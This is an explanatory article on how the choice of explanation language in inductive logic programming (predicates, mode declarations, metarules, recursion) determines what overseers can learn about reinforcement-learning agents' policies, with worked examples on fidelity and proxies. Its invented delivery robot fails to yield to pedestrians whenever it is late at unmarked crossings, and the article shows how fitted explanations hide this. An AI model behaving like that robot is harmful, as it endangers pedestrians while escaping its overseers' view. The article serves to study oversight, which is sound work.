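# How the choice of explanation language shapes what overseers can see in AI behavior

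## What is an explanation language?

An explanation language is the vocabulary and grammar in which people write explanations of an AI system's behavior. The vocabulary is a set of named properties and relations, such as "is late" or "is the parent of", and the grammar determines how those names combine into sentences. Someone has to choose both before anyone can write an explanation, and no explanation can include something the language can't express, even if the system's behavior depends heavily on it.

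The choice of explanation language matters most when nobody can read the system itself. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, the thing to explain is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes a policy as a mapping from each situation either to one action or to a probability for every action. That mapping could fit in a table for a tiny game, but for a driving or robot agent it is usually stored in the weights of a neural network, and an overseer (the person or team who must judge the system) can learn almost nothing by reading them. The overseer typically reads a description that a second program has fitted to traces, which are records of the situations the agent met and the actions it took.

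### From a policy to a description

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) works through the whole chain with a simulated car at a road junction. The agent driving the car receives six numbers for each of up to fifteen vehicles: two for position, two for velocity and two for heading. It can speed up, slow down or hold its speed. It loses 5 points of reward for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the destination.

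The researchers recorded traces of this agent and ran every situation through a feature map, which turns the raw numbers into short factual statements. For example, same_lane(3) means that vehicle 3 is in the agent's lane, and obs_is_close(3,20) means that it is less than 20 units away. A program called ILASP then searched for the shortest set of rules that accounted for the agent's choices. In plain English, the rules for the fully trained agent are that the car sets its speed mainly by its distance from vehicles crossing the junction, and speeds up only when nothing is in the way.

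An overseer can use a sentence like that. But people had settled a good deal of it before ILASP processed a single trace.

Veronese and colleagues chose a feature map that records only positions, so the rules cannot use velocity or heading, which account for four of the six numbers. If the agent brakes for fast cars and ignores slow ones, no rule can describe that behavior in terms of speed. They also chose the predicates, which are named properties or relations that are true or false of things. The six predicates cover distance, lanes, what is in front and who is crossing. Each rule pairs one action with a list of conditions on the present moment, so it cannot include a condition like "it has been slowing for three steps". Where several sets of rules fit, ILASP returns the shortest.

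Machine learning researchers have long called such choices "bias", a term that does not imply unfairness here. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, distinguish representational bias, which covers the language and its basic terms, from procedural bias, which covers the order of search and preferences such as the one for short answers. In their example, a learner sees a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. A learner that describes blocks by size and color may conclude that small blue blocks are stable and small red ones are not, while one that describes them only by shape may conclude that cubes are stable and spheres are not. Both conclusions fit the two blocks, but only the second learner would predict that a small blue sphere will roll.

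### The lego builder task

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning that finds logical rules to account for examples. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces the field with a toy task in which four people report their job, whether they enjoy lego and whether they are happy.

| Person | Job | Enjoys lego | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| alice | lego builder | yes | yes |
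| claire | estate agent | yes | no |
| bob | lego builder | no | no |
| dave | estate agent | no | no |

ILP stores this as logic. The first two columns of answers become six facts, among them lego_builder(alice) and enjoys_lego(claire). These facts are the background knowledge, B. The last column supplies the examples: happy(alice) is the one positive example, and happy(bob), happy(claire) and happy(dave) are the negative ones. What the system looks for is a hypothesis, H, made of rules like this one:

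`happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).`

Here A stands for anyone, `:-` means "if", and the comma means "and". The conclusion before the `:-` is called the head of the rule, and the conditions after it are called the body.

In the most common version of the ILP problem, the task is to find a hypothesis H such that

- H together with B entails every positive example, and
- H together with B entails no negative example.

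H and B entail a statement if it is true in every situation in which H and B are both true. Researchers call a hypothesis complete if it meets the first demand and consistent if it meets the second.

Each of the three predicates (lego_builder, estate_agent, enjoys_lego) is either in a rule's body or not, so there are 2³ = 8 possible rules about A. Cropper and Dumančić test the six that have one or two conditions. The other two, one with no conditions and one with all three, are quick to add.

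| Conditions for happy(A) | Whom the rule makes happy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | inconsistent |
| lego_builder | alice, bob | inconsistent |
| estate_agent | claire, dave | incomplete and inconsistent |
| enjoys_lego | alice, claire | inconsistent |
| lego_builder, estate_agent | nobody | incomplete |
| lego_builder, enjoys_lego | alice | fits |
| estate_agent, enjoys_lego | claire | incomplete and inconsistent |
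| all three | nobody | incomplete |

One rule out of eight survives, but that result depends on the language as well as the data. If we remove enjoys_lego from the vocabulary, alice and bob share exactly the same facts, so any rule that classifies alice as happy also classifies bob as happy, and no solution exists. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) called this a fundamental difficulty for learners with a fixed language, because the right concept may be impossible to describe and therefore to learn.

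Enlarging the language changes the answer as well. Allow the word "not" in the body, and a second rule fits all four people:

`happy(A) :- enjoys_lego(A), not estate_agent(A).`

The second explanation has two conditions, like the first, so a preference for short rules gives no reason to choose between them. But under one, people are happy if they have the right job for their hobby, while under the other, they are happy if they have the hobby and don't work in real estate. The two explanations therefore give different predictions for a teacher who enjoys lego.

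Real examples contain errors, so most ILP systems accept hypotheses that don't fit every example. Aleph, a widely used system, by default scores a hypothesis by the number of positive examples it entails minus the number of negative examples it entails. ILP must also be adapted to learn from traces. In the junction study, each recorded moment is an example with its own set of facts, the head of a rule is an action, and the available actions that the agent did not take serve as negative examples.

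### What counts as false

The lego facts don't include a statement that bob dislikes lego; they only leave out enjoys_lego(bob). ILP usually follows the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if it is neither given nor implied by what is given. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with a two-line program: it is sunny, and I am happy if it is sunny and not a weekday. The program neither includes nor implies "it is a weekday", so that counts as false, and it follows that I am happy. If the fact that it is a weekday is added, that conclusion no longer follows.

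This can mislead someone judging an agent. Suppose the feature map fails to register a car hidden behind a lorry. The facts for that moment are then identical to the facts for an empty road, so a condition such as "nothing is in the way" comes out true merely because no car was recorded.

However, the assumption applies only to statements that the vocabulary can express. In the junction study, same_lane(3) can be false, but the vocabulary has no way to express "Vehicle 3 is going fast", so that statement can be neither true nor false.

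### Fidelity

The usual measure of a fitted description is fidelity: the share of cases in which the explanation predicts what the system actually does. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives the formula for n cases:

fidelity = (cases in which explanation and system give the same output) / n

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes fidelity, which is how well an explanation imitates the black box, from accuracy, which is how well it predicts unseen cases. *ReShap* (2026), a study of agents that play video games, measures fidelity by counting how often the explanation and the policy pick the same action. When the output is a number, an average relative error replaces the count. Fidelity is always judged against the system under study, so an explanation that copies the system's mistakes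 gains fidelity.

High fidelity therefore does not guarantee good play. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple statistical model of one Ms. Pac-Man agent had a fidelity of 82.9% and still played badly. A decision tree fitted to another agent, in the game Road Runner, played very well even though its fidelity was only 54.7%, which makes it a poor description of that agent. High fidelity to a system also does not guarantee accurate predictions about the world. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted simple models to neural networks that predict numbers. In several cases, models that closely matched their networks predicted the real data worse than a plain linear model trained directly on those data.

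A more practical worry for oversight is that fidelity is an average. If a car holds its speed in 95% of recorded moments, the explanation "it always holds its speed" has 95% fidelity but leaves out every time the car braked. One remedy in *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, is to compute fidelity separately for each kind of output. This helps only with actions that appear in the traces. *ReShap* omitted one type of explanation for two of its agents because the recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions. A one-line description would have 100% fidelity on such a record, but an overseer would still not know what the agent does in other circumstances.

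### Fitted afterwards or readable from the start

The explanations discussed so far are all ones that people fit to a finished black box. The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, so that the text they read is what makes the decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using such models when the stakes are high. Rudin reasons that an explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because a perfect match would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

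Rudin's other argument seems to me^ the more serious one.

A copy can agree with the original almost everywhere but rely on different features. One example involves COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered in their model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, race in the journalists' model was a proxy, a predicate that stands in for the real cause because the two usually occur together. Measuring fidelity cannot reveal a proxy as long as the two keep occurring together, and even 100% fidelity on a finite set of traces would not rule one out. Rudin would call such models summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

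In reinforcement learning, Saulières lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable stand-in to an opaque one. The language of a readable policy limits what the agent can do. A stand-in leaves the agent's behavior unchanged, so its language limits only what the overseer can see. Even a policy written as explicit rules can be hard to follow. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, note that decision trees extracted from neural networks often remain too large for people to understand reliably.

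### Why look at inductive logic programming?

Every method of explanation has a language, but most leave it implicit. For example, a heat map over a photograph, which Rudin discusses, can show which parts of the image a network uses but not how it uses them, and this restriction is left unstated.

In ILP, people write the explanation language down. *ALBI* (2026) describes how a user of Popper, a current ILP system, declares which predicate to learn, which predicates may serve as conditions, and how many variables, conditions and rules a hypothesis may have. ILASP's documentation page *Mode Declarations* lists seven lines of such declarations, followed by the rules they permit. An experimenter can delete one line, repeat the search on the same traces and compare the two explanations. This is hard to do with a human analyst, who cannot temporarily unlearn a word.

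*ALBI* replaces Popper's exhaustive rule generator with a language model. It keeps the list of allowed predicates but drops the explicit limits on size, relying instead on the model's learned preferences for plausible rules. The search is faster, but it is no longer guaranteed to cover every permitted rule, and nobody can print out the preferences that now guide it.

ILP researchers wrote down their restrictions to make the search feasible, not to help overseers. Cropper and Dumančić explain that without restrictions the set of possible hypotheses is infinite, and *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (2026) gives the same reason. Even a modest vocabulary can allow many possible rules. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) puts the number for one conclusion and h available conditions at 2 to the power h, which is 8 for the lego task and more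 than a billion for thirty conditions. So experts have traditionally picked the background knowledge by hand, according to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021). The field mostly judges a restriction by learning time and by accuracy on new examples.

Those experiments can show directly how a missing predicate affects a learner. In most of this literature, the effect on a person who relies on the learner's rules is an inference that needs its own evidence.

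## How does inductive logic programming fix which explanations are possible?

An ILP system can return only explanations in its hypothesis space, the set of all explanations that the language permits. Users define that space before the search starts by declaring a language bias.

Cropper and Dumančić divide language bias into syntactic and semantic restrictions. A syntactic restriction limits the form of a rule, for example which predicates or how many variables it may contain. A semantic restriction limits what the learned rules may imply. Cropper and Morel (2020) mention two semantic restrictions in *Learning programs by learning from failures*. A relation may have to be functional, meaning each input has only one output, or irreflexive, meaning nothing stands in the relation to itself.

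Both syntactic and semantic restrictions can hide behavior. The junction study's vocabulary had no predicate for speed, which is a syntactic restriction. A semantic restriction might require every situation to lead to exactly one action. No set of rules that meets this requirement can describe an agent that sometimes brakes and sometimes holds its speed in the same situation.

### Mode declarations

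Mode declarations are the most popular way to write a language bias. Stephen Muggleton, who founded the field, introduced them in 1995 with an ILP system called Progol. A `modeh` declaration permits a predicate in the head of a rule, and a `modeb` declaration permits one in the body. Cropper and Dumančić give six declarations for learning a relation between a list and a character:

```
modeh(1,target(+list,-char)).
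modeb(*,empty(+list)).
modeb(1,equal(+char,-char)).
modeb(*,tail(+list,-list)).
modeb(*,head(+list,-char)).
modeb(1,member(+list,-list)).
```

The predicate `head(A,B)` is true when B is the first element of the list A, and `tail(A,B)` is true when B is the rest of the list. For example, the head of [c,a,t] is c and its tail is [a,t]. The head of a list is unrelated to the head of a rule.

The number or star at the start of a declaration is the recall. It limits how many times one rule may use the declaration and how many alternative answers the system considers for the condition. A star means no limit. A person has at most two parents and four grandparents, so a recall of 2 is enough for `parent` and 4 for `grandparent`.

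The words `list` and `char` are types. A variable must keep the same type wherever it appears in a rule.

The mark in front of each type shows how the argument gets its value. A plus marks an input, a variable that already has a value from the head of the rule or an earlier condition. A minus marks an output, a variable whose value the condition supplies. A hash sign, which this list doesn't use, marks a constant. In Aleph, `modeb(*,length(+list,#int))` permits conditions with a specific number, such as `length(A,3)`.

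These six lines permit the following rule, which picks out the second element of a list:

`target(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).`

`tail` can take A because A is the rule's input, and it returns C. `head` can take C because C is a list, and it returns B, the character the rule must output.

If we swap the two predicates, the modes forbid the result:

`target(A,B) :- head(A,C), tail(C,B).`

The `modeh` line requires B to be a character, but the second argument of `tail` is a list. (C clashes as well, because `head` supplies a character where `tail` needs a list.) The modes also forbid this rule, for a different reason:

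`target(A,B) :- empty(A), head(C,B).`

Here the types are fine, but `head` needs C as an input and nothing has given C a value.

Both forbidden rules are useless, and modes are attractive because they remove many such rules from the search. They can also remove useful ones. The manual for SWI-Prolog's *aleph*, a version of the Aleph system, warns that types are only names, and that Aleph treats variables of different types as distinct even when one type is a special case of the other. Suppose someone describes a junction with one predicate for a `car` in the agent's lane and another for a `vehicle` that is crossing. No rule could then express that the same car is doing both, although each declaration looks reasonable by itself.

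Some systems use only some of these parts. ILASP, which produced the rules in the junction study, omits the input and output marks because the order of conditions does not matter in the logic language its rules are written in.

### The bottom clause

Progol and Aleph narrow the search further by starting from a single positive example. They first build its bottom clause, the most specific rule the modes allow that still covers the example. Roughly, this rule contains every permitted condition that is true of the example. They then search only for rules more general than the bottom clause, mostly by leaving out some of its conditions.

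Cropper and Dumančić show this with two shapes. Shape s1 is a red square and s2 is a blue triangle. The background knowledge also includes the rules that squares are rectangles and rectangles are polygons. For the positive example `pos(s1)`, Aleph builds this bottom clause:

`pos(A) :- red(A), square(A), rectangle(A), polygon(A).`

The four conditions have 16 subsets, from the empty one, which makes everything positive, to the full rule. Aleph cannot learn a condition from this example if the bottom clause omits it. Omitting `blue(A)` does no harm, since s1 isn't blue and a rule that required blue could not cover it. But the bottom clause can also omit a condition that is true of the example, and then the learner may miss the real reason for a behavior.

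Muggleton's procedure for building the clause shows how this happens:

1. Match the example to a `modeh` declaration and replace its values with variables. The input values form a list of known things.
2. For each `modeb` declaration, fill the input places with known things of the right type, in every possible way, and query the background knowledge. Keep as many answers as the recall allows.
3. Add each answer to the rule as a condition, and add its output values to the known things.
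4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, by default three.

With fewer than ten declarations, the result usually has under 100 conditions. A true condition is missing if nobody declared its predicate or if it concerns something too many steps away from the example. Muggleton illustrates the step limit with a rule for factorials, `f(A,B) :- d(A,C), f(C,D), m(A,D,B)`, which multiplies A by the factorial of the number below it. C is one step from the head of the rule and D is two steps away, so the rule needs at least two rounds. Similarly, if `directly_ahead` were the only predicate linking cars on a road, the default of three rounds would reach the third car ahead of the agent but not the fourth.

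A low recall can also drop true conditions, and this can be harder to spot. Muggleton demonstrates Progol on the example `p(5)` with two body declarations that compare a number to a constant, each with a recall of 3. Progol prints this bottom clause, in which `=<` means "is at most":

`p(A) :- 3=<A, 4=<A, 5=<A, A=<5, A=<6, A=<7.`

The recall of 3 has left three lower bounds and three upper bounds, all close to 5. Suppose that p holds for every whole number from 1 to 10, and that 0 and 11 are negative examples. The modes permit the correct rule, `p(A) :- 1=<A, A=<10`. But if Progol picks its bounds in the same way for other examples, the lower bound 1 appears only in the bottom clauses for 1, 2 and 3, and the upper bound 10 only in those for 8, 9 and 10. Since no single bottom clause contains both, Progol can at best return two rules, one for 1 to 5 and one for 6 to 10. If p were an action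 and A a distance, an overseer might well conclude that the agent treats 5 as a threshold, even though the break comes entirely from the recall of 3 in two mode declarations.

Anyone who suspects a problem like this can check the bottom clause. The SWI-Prolog manual lists a command, `sat`, that builds the bottom clause for any chosen positive example, and another that prints it. If a suspected cause is missing from the bottom clause, its absence from the final rules is not evidence that the agent ignores it.

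After the search, Aleph adds the best rule it found to its hypothesis, removes the examples that this rule covers, and starts again with one of the remaining examples. With the usual settings, the outcome can depend on the order of the examples in the file.

The search can also miss a rule even when all its parts are in the bottom clause. In a case Muggleton reports, the missing rule computes U times V by subtracting one from U, multiplying the result by V, and adding V. Progol misses it because it goes through the bottom clause in a fixed order, and the additions come before the multiplication whose result they need. So when an explanation is missing, the cause may be the language or the search, and new vocabulary won't help if the search skipped a rule that was already available.

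### Popper's predicate declarations

Popper, which Cropper and Morel introduced, requires much less input. Apart from limits on size, its user only has to list the predicates permitted in the head and in the body, with lines such as `head_pred(last,2)` and `body_pred(tail,2)`, where 2 is the number of arguments. Types and further prohibitions are optional. An overseer can check this list against a list of suspected causes in a few minutes, while a page of modes with recalls and marks would take longer.

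Cropper and Morel note that their declarations are almost identical to Aleph's "determinations", which list the background predicates that may help to define a target. An Aleph user who forgets all the determinations will easily notice the mistake, because Aleph builds no rules. But if the user forgets one out of twenty, the run finishes normally and the output doesn't show that one is missing.

Popper also builds no bottom clause. It generates a whole program, tests it on the examples, and uses each failure to discard other programs that must fail too. Cropper and Morel's illustration has eight candidate programs for finding the last element of a list:

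- Popper first tries `last(A,B) :- head(A,B)`, which returns the first element and covers no positive example. Extra conditions can only make a rule cover less, so Popper also discards two longer versions of it.
- It then tries `last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B)`, which returns the second element and so covers a negative example, that the last letter of "emma" is m. Extra rules can only make a program cover more, so two programs that contain this rule go as well.
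- Of the two programs left, `last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B)` fits all the examples, and Popper returns it.

Popper settles eight candidates with three tests, and every program it discards without a test would have failed. Cropper and Morel prove that this pruning never removes the best solution. Popper's result is therefore easier to interpret than Aleph's, because if Popper finishes its search and finds nothing, the declared language contains no program that fits the examples. The version they describe requires a perfect fit, so a few wrongly recorded examples could also cause Popper to find nothing.

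### Metarules and recursion

The winning program above uses `reverse`, which someone had to supply. With only `head`, `tail` and `empty`, a program that finds the last element must take a different form, and a learner can find it only if the user permits that form.

A metarule is a template for a whole rule, with blanks for the names of the predicates. The most common one is the chain metarule:

`P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B).`

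If the system puts `grandparent` in place of P and `parent` in place of both Q and R, it gets

`grandparent(A,B) :- parent(A,C), parent(C,B).`

Cropper and Dumančić see it as an advantage that metarules require little knowledge from the user, who doesn't have to specify recalls, types or marks. But metarules also fix the exact form of every rule. For example, a natural definition of siblings is "C is a parent of A, and C is a parent of B", which isn't a chain from A to B. A learner with only `parent` and the chain metarule can therefore define grandparents and more distant descendants but not siblings, however many example pairs it gets.

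The most damaging omission is probably recursion, where a rule uses the predicate that it defines. Cropper and Dumančić use three examples: the last letters of "machine", "learning" and "algorithm" are e, g and m. This program finds the last letter of a word of any length:

```
last(A,B) :- head(A,B), tail(A,T), empty(T).
last(A,B) :- tail(A,T), last(T,B).
```

The program `last` finds the last element of a list recursively. If nothing follows the first element, the first element is the last one. Otherwise, the last element of the list is the last element of its tail. To find this program, a system that uses metarules needs a recursive template, such as `R(A,B) :- P(A,C), R(C,B)`, and a system that uses modes needs a `modeb` declaration for `last` itself. Cropper and Dumančić point out that without this declaration, the system cannot find a program that works for lists of any length, even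 though it has all the background predicates.

A program without recursion could still fit the examples. One rule could handle seven-letter words by taking the tail seven times, checking that nothing is left, and returning the last letter. That rule needs nine conditions, and the rules for eight- and nine-letter words need ten and eleven. The full program has three rules and 30 conditions, while the recursive program has two rules and five conditions. The longer program has 100% fidelity on the three examples but gives no answer for a ten-letter word. The same problem arises with an agent that works through a queue until it is empty. A language without recursion would describe this one habit as separate rules for queues of one, two and three items, and an overseer could easily miss that the rules all describe the same habit.

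A learner that is allowed to use recursion may still fail to find a recursive program. Cropper and Morel explain that systems such as Aleph, which build a program one rule at a time, need examples of both the base case and the recursive step. If the task is to find the last letter of a word, a recursive rule helps with "machine" only if the system can already establish that the last letter of "achine" is e.

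### Weak and strong bias

A weak bias permits so many rules that the search may never finish, while a strong one permits so few that it may exclude the right answer. Cropper and Dumančić call this trade-off one of the major problems that keep ILP from wide use.

A larger vocabulary can sometimes speed up the search. *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hunter, 2021) describes the task of recognizing palindromes, words that read the same in both directions. Given predicates for the first, middle and last parts of a word and for its length, a modern ILP system takes just under a minute to find a program of three rules, one of them recursive. With `reverse` added to the vocabulary, it finds `palindrome(A) :- reverse(A,A)` almost immediately. But users rarely know in advance which added predicate will help, and each of the others enlarges the search.

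If rules have a single variable and at most three conditions, n predicates allow 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)/6 possible rule bodies. This is about what Aleph permits by default, since its limit of four literals per rule includes the head.

| Predicates | No condition | One | Two | Three | All bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,351 |
| 40 | 1 | 40 | 780 | 9,880 | 10,701 |

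Twice the vocabulary means about eight times as many rules to test. The number of examples needed to choose among them grows far more slowly. To see why, call a rule bad if it is wrong in more than a fraction e of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − e, and fits m independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − e)^m, which is less than exp(−em). If the hypothesis space H contains |H| rules, the chance that any bad rule fits all m examples is therefore less than |H| × exp(−em). To keep that chance below d, it is enough to have

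m = (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d)).

ILP researchers call this result the Blumer bound. To be 95% sure that a rule is right at least 95% of the time (e = d = 0.05), the bound requires 205 examples with 20 predicates and 246 with 40. Doubling the number of predicates therefore makes the search space eight times as large but requires only a fifth more data.

The gap widens for programs with several rules. *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) gives an upper limit of (t × p^(j+1))^n programs for learners that use metarules (rule templates), where p is the number of predicates, t is the number of templates, j is the most conditions a template can have, and n is the number of rules in a program. If the templates have two conditions, doubling p multiplies this limit by 8 for one-rule programs and by 8^6, or 262,144, for six-rule programs. At the same 95% levels, the bound on examples rises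 by about 250 for six-rule programs.

For oversight, this suggests leaning towards the larger vocabulary where computing time allows. An overseer can often easily record more traces of an agent in a simulator, but more traces can't make up for a vocabulary that lacks the right predicate.

That conclusion relies on a bound that assumes the true rule is in the space. Cropper and Dumančić state that searching the smaller of two spaces will result in fewer errors, provided that the target hypothesis is in both. If it is in neither, there may be no rule in either space that fits every example. A system that tolerates errors will then return the best rule available, but the bound guarantees nothing about that rule. The bound also assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same mix of cases that the rule will face later. Successive moments in a trace resemble one another, so 246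 moments from one drive provide much less evidence than 246 separate situations.

### Does surplus background knowledge do harm?

Cropper and Dumančić cite several experiments in which irrelevant background knowledge made learning worse, though they call the problem under-researched. Cropper's study of forgetting tested this effect on an unusually large scale. The learner worked through up to 20,000 small tasks and could add each program it learned to its background knowledge for later tasks. One version kept every program. Another "forgot" duplicates, so if two learned predicates had the same definition when spelled out in full, only one stayed available. Each task had a single example, and the learner had 60 seconds for each program size it tried, up to six rules.

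In one set of tasks, the learner built Lego structures on a board six positions long. The version that kept everything got substantially worse after 12,000 tasks, and at 20,000 it solved only about 80% of them. The version that dropped duplicates solved all of them and was three times as fast by the end.

In the other set, the learner planned the movements of a robot carrying a ball around a six-by-six grid. Here the version that kept everything lost less than 1%, which surprised Cropper. Its library of learned programs had become so useful that it rarely had to write more than two new rules. Dropping duplicates still doubled the speed.

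So the evidence for harm is real but mixed. Cropper counted the tasks for which the learner found a program in time and did not measure how accurate the programs were on new cases. Running out of time is a visible failure, which is less dangerous for an overseer than a neat but false rule. The surplus predicates were also redundant by design. Removing one of two identical predicates does not reduce what the language can express, so the lego result does not support dropping predicates that merely look irrelevant. Cropper also tested something closer to that, a version that discarded predicates when their estimated future use seemed too low to justify keeping them, but it discarded almost nothing and did no better than keeping everything.

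Hunter looked for a way to keep a large vocabulary and still search quickly. The method builds bottom clauses before Popper starts and uses them to rule out programs in advance. On a standard toy problem about trains, it cut learning times more than tenfold on average, and it helped Popper handle growing numbers of irrelevant predicates. Hunter proves that the method loses no solutions when it uses the bottom clauses of negative examples, but with positive examples it can remove some. These losses were not a serious limitation in Hunter's experiments. Still, the faster version's results are somewhat harder to interpret than Popper's, because a program that the declarations permit may be missing.

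### Learning the bias from data

A program might take over the hard task of choosing a bias. Aleph has a procedure, based on work by McCreath and Sharma, that extracts types and modes from the background knowledge. It treats an argument as an input if its values overlap enough with those of a type already in use. It looks for the assignment with the most inputs because that produces the largest bottom clause. This preference is sensible for oversight because it errs on the side of a weak bias. Aleph's manual lists the procedure among several features that are at a very early stage and less reliable than the rest of the program. Cropper and Dumančić mention a few later attempts but still regard choosing modes as a major challenge.

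Progress on metarules has been more theoretical. Metarules are logical statements, so researchers can reason about them, and some have identified small sets of metarules that are enough to learn every program in certain restricted classes. For an arbitrary task, however, Cropper and Dumančić write that nobody yet knows how to determine which metarules to use.

Cropper's forgetting learner also revises its own bias by changing the list of permitted predicates from task to task. Except in newer work where language models write the declarations, these methods start from background knowledge that people have supplied. Aleph's procedure can infer that the first argument of `same_lane` is a vehicle, but it cannot derive a mode for `is_fast` if the feature map never recorded speed.

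## What happens to behavior that the language cannot express?

An ILP system still returns an explanation when its language has no word for speed. The explanation an overseer reads for the moments when speed mattered depends on which other words and rule forms were available.

In an invented example, a delivery robot meets pedestrians at crossings 1,000 times. It fails to yield whenever it is late and the crossing is unmarked, and yields otherwise. Its policy has no randomness.

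| | Unmarked crossing | Marked crossing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 50 (fails to yield) | 50 (yields) | 100 |
| On time | 400 (yields) | 500 (yields) | 900 |
| Total | 450 | 550 | 1,000 |

### Without the word "late"

Suppose the feature map records whether a crossing is marked but not whether the robot is late. The 50 failures then have the same description as 400 encounters in which the robot yielded. A rule that predicts failure at unmarked crossings would be wrong 400 times, so the best explanation is "the robot always yields", which is wrong 50 times and has 95% fidelity.

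This is a lost exception, a rare behavior that disappears from the description. An overseer who trusts the explanation might approve the robot for streets where it endangers people every time it runs late. Researchers have tested whether such omissions mislead readers, using explanations of bail decisions. Computing fidelity separately for each action reveals that something is missing, though not which word to add, because the explanation is right in 100% of the cases where the robot yields and 0% of the cases where it fails to.

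Some languages allow probabilities. The best explanation could then be "at unmarked crossings, the robot fails to yield 11% of the time". The frequency is correct, but an engineer might read this as an occasional malfunction and start looking for a faulty sensor. ILP systems that tolerate errors can have the same effect less visibly, since they may treat the 50 failures as recording errors. Either way, the overseer dismisses a systematic behavior as noise, when it looks random only because the explanation leaves out "late".

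Averages can hide large local errors in trained networks too. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network to separate two classes of points in a plane and picked 50 points where the network gave both classes nearly equal probability. Around each point, Burger fitted a simple model to the network's outputs and compared the two models' probabilities. The mean squared difference was 0.054 over the whole neighborhood but 0.109 within 0.3 units of the chosen point, the region the simple model was supposed to describe. Only about 4% of the test points lie that close, so they barely affect the average.

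### With "late" but only one condition per rule

Suppose we now add "late" to the vocabulary, but allow only rules for failing to yield, each with at most one condition. If no rule applies, we predict that the robot yields.

| Condition for failing to yield | Failures predicted | False alarms | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rule | 0 of 50 | 0 | 95% |
| late | 50 of 50 | 50 | 95% |
| unmarked | 50 of 50 | 400 | 60% |
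| late, or unmarked (two rules) | 50 of 50 | 450 | 55% |

The best fidelity is still 95%. An overseer who added "late" as an experiment and looked only at the score might well conclude that lateness doesn't affect the robot's behavior.

"The robot fails to yield when it is late" is an overgeneral rule because it extends a real behavior to 50 encounters at marked crossings where the robot did yield. It has the same fidelity as "always yields" because fidelity counts a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. But someone who believes the overgeneral rule might give the robot looser schedules, which would prevent the failures, while someone who believes that the robot always yields would do nothing.

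If the language allows two conditions per rule, one rule describes the policy exactly:

`fails_to_yield(A) :- late(A), unmarked(A).`

There is also a less obvious repair, which keeps the limit of one condition but changes the head. If the rules are about yielding and may contain "not", these two are enough:

```
yields(A) :- not late(A).
yields(A) :- not unmarked(A).
```

The first rule covers the 900 on-time encounters and the second covers the 550 at marked crossings. They overlap in 500 cases, so together they cover exactly the 950 encounters in which the robot yielded, and fidelity is 100%. The two rules can express this behavior because rules with the same head are alternatives. The robot fails to yield only when it is late and the crossing is unmarked, so it yields whenever it is on time or the crossing is marked.

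A `modeh` declaration therefore sets the topic of an explanation and can also determine whether an exact explanation exists at all. The new head doesn't help by itself, though. Without "not", or equivalent predicates such as `on_time` and `marked`, short rules about yielding can again do no better than "always yields". An overseer could use the same traces to learn rules for failing and for yielding, then compare their fidelity. A large difference would suggest that the grammar is too restrictive.

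### When another word stands in for the cause

Suppose now that rules may have two conditions, but the feature map records "evening" instead of "late". Of the 1,000 encounters, 120 happen in the evening. The robot is late in 90 of them (45 at unmarked crossings) and on time in 30 (12 at unmarked crossings). This gives the following counts for unmarked crossings:

| | Late (fails to yield) | On time (yields) |
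|---|---|---|
| Evening | 45 | 12 |
| Rest of the day | 5 | 388 |

The best explanation is now "the robot fails to yield in the evening at unmarked crossings". It gives 12 false alarms and misses 5 failures, for 17 errors and 98.3% fidelity. The scores look good even when failures and yielding are scored separately, at 90% for failures and 98.7% for yielding.

But the robot's policy does not depend on the time of day. "Evening" is a proxy, like race in the journalists' model of COMPAS. The evening explanation also has higher fidelity than "the robot fails to yield when it is late", which has 95% fidelity but includes part of the real cause. An operator who believed the evening explanation might squeeze all evening deliveries into the afternoon. If that made the robot late more often, it would fail to yield more often.

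Staged encounters can expose the mistake. At an unmarked crossing, there are four combinations to try:

| Staged encounter | Predicted by the "evening" rule | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Late, evening | fails to yield | fails to yield |
| Late, noon | yields | fails to yield |
| On time, evening | fails to yield | yields |
| On time, noon | yields | yields |

Overseers can detect the proxy only when the robot is late at noon or on time in the evening. At marked crossings they can't detect it even then, because the robot is always predicted to yield and always does.

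An overseer who has never thought of lateness can still rule out the evening as the cause by replaying a recorded evening failure at noon with everything else unchanged, including the time left until the delivery is due. If the overseer moves the clock back from 7 p.m. to noon but leaves the deadline at 6:50 p.m., the robot is no longer late. It will therefore yield, and the test will seem to confirm that the evening was the cause.

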